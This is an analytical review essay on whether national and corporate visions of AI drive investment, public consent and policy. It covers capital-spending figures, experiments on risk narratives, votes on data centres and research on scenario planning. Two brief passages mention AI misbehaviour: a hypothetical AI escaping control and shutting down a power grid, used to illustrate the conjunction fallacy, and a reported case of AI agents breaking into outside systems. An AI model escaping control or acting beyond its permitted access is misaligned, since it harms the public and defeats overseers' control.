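Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes their capital spending from company filings and, for 2026, mostly from managers' forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change on the year before | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
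| 2022 | 155 | | ChatGPT comes out in November |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | |
| 2024 | 226 | +51% | Altman and Amodei publish their hopeful essays in the autumn |
| 2025 | 381 | +69% | AI 2027 appears in April, America's AI Action Plan in July |
| 2026 (forecast in June) | 755 | +98% | OpenAI publishes its industrial policy paper in April |

The forecast for 2026 equals about 2.4% of American GDP, well above the peak of about 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s, although the companies spend part of the money abroad. The forecast also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that AI accounts for about 75% of the total, which would be roughly $570 billion. The companies have since raised their plans. In June the forecasts for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft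 and Meta totaled $690 billion, and by October the four planned to spend up to about $740 billion.

The dates make it unlikely that any of the visions in the table started the rise in spending. Spending was growing by 50% a year before Trump returned to office, and most of the 2024 increase must have been under way before Altman and Amodei published. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which measures capital spending against revenue, dates the change to 2023. Either way, it came after ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT drew in the investment and the faster development then worried people. That is a simpler explanation than the critics' claim that talk of extinction fed the hype and drew in investment.

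Three other explanations for the size of the boom are revenue, better AI and rivalry.

By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, less than a fifth of the five companies' AI spending that year. The gap is smaller than it looks, because data centres earn money for years and the cloud companies have many other customers. Still, the spending makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Wachter and Wachter observe that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in step with their spending. They find that the investment projected through 2027 is reasonable if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive. That productivity gain alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, and further gains of the same size could add as much as 58.

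Current revenue explains part of the boom and expected revenue explains much more of it, which returns us to Beckert's argument. Even contracts are not fully independent of these expectations. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how such deals can become circular: a cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer spends the money on that company's computers, and the company books it as revenue. The sale is real, but it is weak evidence of demand from outside the circle. Lenders seem less convinced than shareholders. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned that share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied and that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

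Better AI is probably the best explanation of why spending kept accelerating when the first enthusiasm for chatbots could have worn off. In two years, the software tasks that leading models could finish grew from ones that take people minutes to ones that take hours, and customers had good reason to pay for that improvement. None of these studies estimates how much of the total spending it accounts for.

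*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions. Each company invests more than is efficient for the economy as a whole, because part of what it hopes to win would otherwise go to a competitor. Using figures from company accounts and published deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand responds less to price. At the lower estimate, a third of the spending is due to the race.

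If that is right, Wachter and Wachter's method overestimates how productive AI will be, because it infers this from what companies are willing to spend on AI. A company in a race may expect to recover its money by taking customers from rivals, so its spending overstates what AI will add to the economy. The BIS result depends on the assumption that only a few companies will win. By 2026 the leading labs were within a couple of months of one another and free Chinese models were widely used, so winning may be worth less than the companies expect.

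Visions may influence total spending most by spreading the belief that there will be few winners. American officials wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, and *The Stories We Govern By*, discussed below, finds that policy elsewhere also describes AI as a contest. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes how hype pushes people to act before an opportunity disappears. A chief executive who believes there will be few winners has a reason to overspend. But seeing in a quarterly report that a competitor has doubled its budget is enough to start a spending race, even without encouragement from Washington.

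There is good evidence that shared expectations move investment, but poor evidence that a particular strategy or essay does. Any effect of such a document on total investment is probably small compared with the effects of ChatGPT, growing revenue and rivalry. Visions more plausibly change where money goes than how much is invested, as China's plan seems to have done in its less favoured cities.

### Fear, hope and attention

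Critics of the AI companies have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the results.

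Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

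People who read about catastrophe rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing one, on a five-point scale. They did not care less about present harms. Their ratings of AI's capacity for present harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. But in the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance after correction. The third experiment, the largest with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this drop.

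The experiments convincingly answer the question they were designed to test, at least for people who have just read a few headlines. Whether hopeful, normative visions crowd out attention to risk is a different question. A frightening story about AI may remind people of its other dangers, while a hopeful one may reassure them, so their effects may differ. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read hopeful headlines, but the regression results in their article cover only the catastrophe headlines. Their data are public, so someone could run the missing comparison with fairly little work.

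Institutions also differ from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but regards agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. A person can easily worry about both bias and extinction, but a ministry with ten specialists has to decide which problems they work on.

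One experiment did reach people who make such decisions. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some emails made their case with a story, some with expert information, and some only described the organisation. Stories worked as well as expert information. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a summary of the study, adds that ethical harm engaged the offices as much as economic competitiveness did, regardless of the legislator's party. This is some evidence against the idea that promises of growth naturally draw attention away from risk. It does not show what legislators do after a year of hearing mostly about growth, or which subject they choose when there is time for only one bill.

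The best support for the idea that hopeful stories crowd out concern about risk comes from *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on American policy. It reports that ethical and social questions received a good deal of attention, but that some of it was superficial and policymakers absorbed the questions into their concern with innovation and geopolitical competition. America's AI Action Plan, which justified interpretability research by the needs of defence, fits this description. On this account, a hopeful vision leaves risk on the agenda but changes the reason for working on it. That could matter because officials who fund safety research to win a race have less reason to fund it when it would slow them down.

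None of the studies here gives yearly figures for safety staff or spending, in a ministry or a lab, from before and after a vision came out. The French audit, for example, divides the first AI strategy's budget into five strands, none of them for risk.

The French case also shows that looking for a drop in risk work after a vision appears can miss crowding out. In 2018 there was very little work on AI risks to cut. If a strategy led officials never to start any, there would be no drop to measure, and only a comparison with a similar country could reveal the effect. The claim that visions crowd out risk work is therefore largely untested, and on present evidence it is the weakest of the three. It also fits poorly with 2026, when the governments in Washington and Beijing both had hopeful visions yet paid more attention to losing control of AI than they ever had.

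### Writing to win consent

In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied appeals to emotion in 22 European strategies from 2017 to 2020, totalling 1,068 pages. They found similar appeals across the continent. Governments connect AI with values such as fairness, then with national pride. Czech officials, for instance, noted that a Czech writer introduced the word "robot". Governments also alternate between hope and fear. The Belgian strategy promises people more time for family and creativity and, a few lines later, warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind".

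Bucher and colleagues checked the close reading with software that scores the emotional tone of sentences. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but negative ones recurred in most of the strategies. Austria's and Iceland's documents were the most negative, while Germany's was comparatively neutral. The check is rough because the software's developers designed it for social media posts, but the results agree with the close reading.

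Unlike most researchers who read AI strategies, Bucher and colleagues also talked to the people who write them. One of the researchers took part in three drafting committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts. An adviser described the aim as creating "something like a political mandate for action". Another said that in one country the president had imposed the rhetoric. Advisers also wanted to calm what one of them called "hysteria" in the media. Bareis and Katzenbach had to infer such motives from the texts, as Barkett did with the essays by Altman and Amodei.

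The advisers wanted support for decisions that governments had yet to make, whereas the claim about legitimation concerns earlier decisions, such as Trump's repeal of the Biden order. One document can serve both purposes. Bucher and colleagues state that they did not measure readers' feelings or trace any effect on behaviour, so they have shown that officials seek consent but not that they obtain it. They also suggest that the strategies may be so similar because officials who repeat the standard story give their opponents less to attack. A strategy could therefore protect its writers from blame even if it persuaded nobody.

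Beckert (2020), in *The exhausted futures of neoliberalism*, uses the term "promissory legitimacy" for the support leaders gain from credible promises about the future. Leaders can lose that credibility. The French audit, for instance, gave people a reason to discount the government's next announcement.

### Do stories narrow the choices?

A story might also win consent by making the alternatives look pointless. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that three popular stories about AI all do this, based on a reading of one text for each.

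| Story | Text | What happens by default | What the reader should support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doom | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Superintelligent AI disempowers humanity or wipes it out | An international "off switch" for AI development |
| Acceleration | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Markets and technology bring abundance, unless regulators interfere | Very little regulation |
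| Present harm | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | AI entrenches the inequalities that already exist | Research led by the communities affected, and refusal to build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev think that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, and that this displaces more flexible policies, such as watching how systems behave in use and adjusting the rules. They see the same pattern in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, and in Biden's order, which set its reporting threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model.

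The argument has some force for MIRI and Andreessen, who present a single way out. It is weaker for DAIR, which asks people to imagine several futures and decide for themselves what to build. Almost any warning also takes the form "this will happen unless we act", which leaves people a choice. The laws have a plainer explanation too, because regulators need a threshold based on something inspectors can measure, such as computing power. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that they cannot say whether the stories reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel.

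Events since then count against the idea that a dominant story keeps policy from changing. Oldenburg and Papyshev cited the Trump administration as their example of the turn to acceleration and described Chinese policy as not concerned with existential risk. By the end of 2026, both governments had moved towards controls on frontier AI without giving up their visions of leadership.

### Voters and data centres

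On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The Action Plan, published 15 months earlier, had made faster construction of data centres a central promise.

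These votes were about particular buildings, not AI, and they overstate national opposition because such measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Nobody knows how the same towns would have voted without the plan. But the votes were decisions with consequences, which makes them better evidence of consent than an opinion poll.

The voters' complaints fit what campaigners have found. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see how the story involves them. People become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They get an electricity bill every month, but a promise that AI will cure diseases or win a contest with China may be as remote from their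 lives as extinction is.

People can also believe that AI will bring benefits and still refuse consent. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of bringing benefits than of causing a catastrophe, but still worried about its present harms. Members of the public at the British government's workshops also wanted useful AI, yet they liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. Researchers could easily use Hoes and Gilardi's method to test consent directly by showing some residents a passage from a national strategy, showing others nothing, and asking both groups whether they would accept a data centre nearby. So far, there is strong evidence that governments write these documents to win consent, but hardly any that the documents win it.

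## Do scenarios change decisions?

There is little good evidence that visions change people's decisions, and anyone who recommends exploratory scenarios instead should have to show that scenarios do. Scenarios are easier to test because planners use them in workshops, where researchers can ask participants before and after what they would do, but only a few researchers have tried this.

### Experiments with students and experts

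Planners often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range typically contains it only about half the time. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) found that information technology professionals were about as overconfident as students. So an official who is 90% sure that AI will cut a department's costs by 5% to 10% should probably give a wider range.

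Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, asked his MBA students to pick strategic issues they knew, forecast figures such as a profit margin or a market share, and put a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But Schoemaker had no control group, so they may have widened their ranges simply because he had made them think again.

Kuhn and Sniezek reported a seemingly opposite result in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996). They had 186 people read one scenario, two or none, and then make forecasts for the next 50 years, such as the size of the world's population. People who had read any scenario were more confident than people who had read none, and two conflicting scenarios made them no less confident than one. Both results could be right, because a person can accept a wider range of outcomes and still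 feel surer of the forecast in the middle of it. This is awkward for planners, though, because readers feel better informed whether or not the scenarios are any good.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, worked with people much closer to real decisions. They ran workshops at an American state transport department, a port and a federal transport agency, which wanted advice on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. At the first two, the day went like this:

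1. Before seeing any scenario, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.
2. Each expert read one scenario and discussed it with the others who had read it. The group voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future, and then everyone answered the original questions again.
3. After lunch, all the groups compared their scenarios and votes, and everyone answered a third time.

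The workshops left the experts' overall confidence about the same. At the port, 70% of the individual judgments changed after the scenarios, but they changed in both directions, so average confidence only moved from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 means certain.

Port experts who changed their minds about an investment mostly moved in the direction the scenario suggested. When their group had found the investment useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% overall. Experts changed only 37% of the judgments they had been completely certain about, compared with 71% of all judgments. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the study's design may have produced this result, because a fully certain supporter could not become more favourable, or that the experts may have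 discounted scenarios that conflicted with the future they expected.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%. This is the most useful result for policy, because a government that is unsure about AI would often do well to keep its options open.

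This study had no control group either, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone who came. Some people would have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. The group votes are also a weak measure, since a persuasive colleague could have swayed both the vote and the later answers. The experts were giving advice and did not have to live with the results.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) studied choices that had consequences, but only within a business game, where players had to abandon a previously successful strategy to win. Those who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and so to switch. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had worked very well for them. If this holds outside the laboratory, scenarios do least for the people who most need to change their minds, such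 as a minister whose growth policy has succeeded so far.

The wording of the instructions matters too. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people for extreme values for outcomes such as coronavirus deaths in Britain. They told some people to keep the values "probable", some to keep them "plausible" and others to make them "surprising". "Probable" and "plausible" produced much the same numbers, while "surprising" produced more extreme ones. This is a problem for planners, who prefer "plausible" because they think it makes people rely less on past events. The OECD called all four of its AI trajectories "plausible", and AI outpaced most of them within a year. A different word might have widened the range, although the OECD's old starting data would still have lowered it.

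### Why a detailed story feels likely

Two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is on its own, but people often judge the combination more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how they tested it with 125 students, who bet real money on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most of the students bet on a sequence that was the same as another option with one extra roll added. The longer sequence looked more typical of the die, but it could never come up without the shorter one.

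Suppose an analyst imagines 1,000 equally likely ways the next five years could go. In 400 of them, a price war leads an AI company to skip safety tests. The company's AI escapes control in 120 of those 400, and it shuts down a power grid in 24 of those 120. In another 26 futures, AI shuts down a grid in some other way. The chance that AI shuts down a grid is therefore 5%, and the chance that it happens through the price war is 2.4%. But a reader may well find the full story more convincing than the claim that AI will shut down a grid, because the price war gives the disaster a cause.

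Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In a 1973 paper that Derbyshire and colleagues quote, Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge likelihood partly by how easily plausible scenarios come to mind. That may be why Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated AI more capable of causing a catastrophe after reading a few headlines. Each detail added to a long story such as AI 2027 makes the events easier to picture, but it also makes that exact story less likely to happen. Working out the details can still help the writers find gaps in their reasoning.

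Schoemaker thinks planners can use people's tendency to overestimate the likelihood of vivid stories to correct their tendency to consider too few futures. Reading several vivid scenarios makes people take more futures seriously. A minister who gave four scenarios a 40% chance each would be wrong, since the total is 160%, but she would be thinking about three futures she had ignored. National visions usually offer only one vivid story, and if she read just that, the same mistake would make her surer of that one future.

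Having several stories can also make people complacent. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* reports experiments in which people who had to come up with several explanations became more willing to put off acting and look for information. But there was also evidence that having several good explanations made people feel they needed no more data. Officials with several polished scenarios could make the same mistake and stop looking for others.

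### The future an organisation already assumes

Lang and Ramírez (2024) argue in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* that every strategy already contains a scenario, because it depends on assumptions about what the world will be like. They call this unexamined future the ghost scenario. One of their examples is the British railway, whose engineers had laid the track for a temperature of 27°C. In July 2022 the air passed 40°C for the first time on record, the rails reached 62°C and bent, and operators cancelled many trains. The railway had depended on the climate staying much the same, whether or not anyone had written that down.

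Planners expose a ghost scenario by asking people what they assume. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how two companies did this. Staff at Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviewed senior managers, listed 15 shared assumptions and had the management team choose a few to question. At Unum, which sells income protection and other employee benefits in Britain, executives expected AI to disrupt jobs only moderately. The strategy team wrote three other futures for 2040 and showed the executives short AI-generated videos of life in each. The futures differed in whether AI mainly replaced workers or created skilled jobs, and in how much the government intervened.

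The article calls both exercises a success, which is unsurprising because two of its writers teach the method at Oxford and the other two work for the companies. It does not name a decision that either company reversed. The method also lets managers choose which of their own assumptions to test, so an assumption they would rather not discuss could go untested.

A normative vision can play the part of a ghost scenario, even though its authors publish it. They publish the goal, but usually not everything that has to be true of the rest of the world for the goal to make sense. Officials who write budgets around the goal may then start to treat a hope as a forecast. Ramirez and colleagues warn that ghost scenarios can contain "wishful or outdated thinking". Their method would work on a national plan too. Here it is applied to America's AI Action Plan:

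| What the plan promises | What it takes for granted | A future that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards | Countries that buy American chips will follow American rules | Buyers run free Chinese models on American chips and write their own rules |
| AI will complement workers | Employers will keep their staff as AI improves | Firms automate most remote jobs within a few years |
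| Data centres will go up faster | Towns will accept them | Voters reject them in local ballots |
| Companies will innovate with few rules | Models will stay within the limits their developers set | AI agents break into outside systems |

The last two futures happened within 16 months of the plan's publication. The officials recommended scenario planning on jobs, so they had doubts about one of the other assumptions. Failed assumptions are easy to pick out afterwards, and every plan leaves some unstated. The exercise is worth doing only in advance, and only if officials are prepared to change the plan.

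Leaders may reject scenarios they find unrealistic. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center by González and Heracleous. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy. The planners wrote three futures, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on destinations for astronauts, as the centre's strategies always had been.

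The centre later built alliances with companies anyway, which González and Heracleous credit to the discussions the scenarios had started. One of them had worked at NASA for more than 30 years and knew the people involved, but an insider may also overrate the effect of such discussions. The success of commercial spaceflight in the following years would probably have pushed NASA towards partnerships even without the scenarios.

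### Criticisms and replies

*The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) describes how, for more than a decade, scholars opened their papers by calling the field's theory "dismal" and its methods chaotic, then added a new theory or classification of their own. This left the field with more theories and classifications and no way to choose between them. Spaniol and Rowland suggest that scholars either accept the variety as a strength or do enough testing to discard what doesn't work. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* (2008) calls the published success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint".

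Chermack and colleagues reply that scenario planning is "both an art and a science" and that there may be no single best way to do it. This is a fair reason not to expect one method to suit everyone, but the parts of a method are still worth testing, as Derbyshire and colleagues did by changing one word.

Supporters of scenario planning concede that its links to decisions are often weak. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell ignored its first scenarios, including one that anticipated a tripling of oil prices, because the central planners who wrote them had involved too few senior leaders, though the standard success story credits scenarios for the company's good handling of the 1973 oil crisis. They also describe a city water utility whose operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios they received. Ten years later, few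 people there wanted to try again.

Making scenarios compulsory has not ensured that they change decisions. Chermack and colleagues summarise an analysis of 24 large Australian companies' public reports on their climate scenarios. Many of the companies treated the exercise as "box-ticking", and only some could point to changes in their investments, business models or risk management.

Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that scenarios need support from other practices, such as flexible strategies, a system for spotting which future is approaching, and leaders who act on what it finds. They cite a chemical company, which they call Alchemy, that stress-tested its Asian supply chain against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios were going ahead smoothly, while the company was suspending those that suited only one. This is a rare example of scenarios linked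 to decisions that outsiders could check. But the scenarios alone may not explain those decisions, because a company with good monitoring and flexible plans might have suspended the same projects without them.

Another criticism is that scenario writers build in their own values, especially when they choose the axes. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, observe that written scenarios typically reflect the outlook of their time and preferences about government and the environment. Self-interest can also affect the choice of scenarios. According to the Australian analysis, companies could pick whichever climate futures flatter them. Practitioners reply that a more varied team will notice more. NASA's planners followed that advice by choosing unconventional thinkers from outside the leadership, which may be partly why the leaders rejected their work. A ministry that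 brings in critics of its AI policy to write scenarios should expect the same resistance, but it would probably get better scenarios.

The hardest criticism to answer is that a set of scenarios can make unequally likely futures look equally likely, as the OECD's four trajectories did. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable", and that nobody can judge probabilities when uncertainty is this deep. Some guides to the method instead advise planners to choose scenarios of roughly equal probability, which would be impossible if nobody could judge probabilities.

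Practitioners can better argue that an unlikely disaster may deserve as many pages as a likely but smaller loss. A 2% chance of losing £500 billion and a 50% chance of losing £20 billion both have an expected loss of £10 billion. But that calculation needs at least a rough likelihood. If the planners don't give one, readers will supply their own, and Derbyshire and colleagues found that people take "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable".
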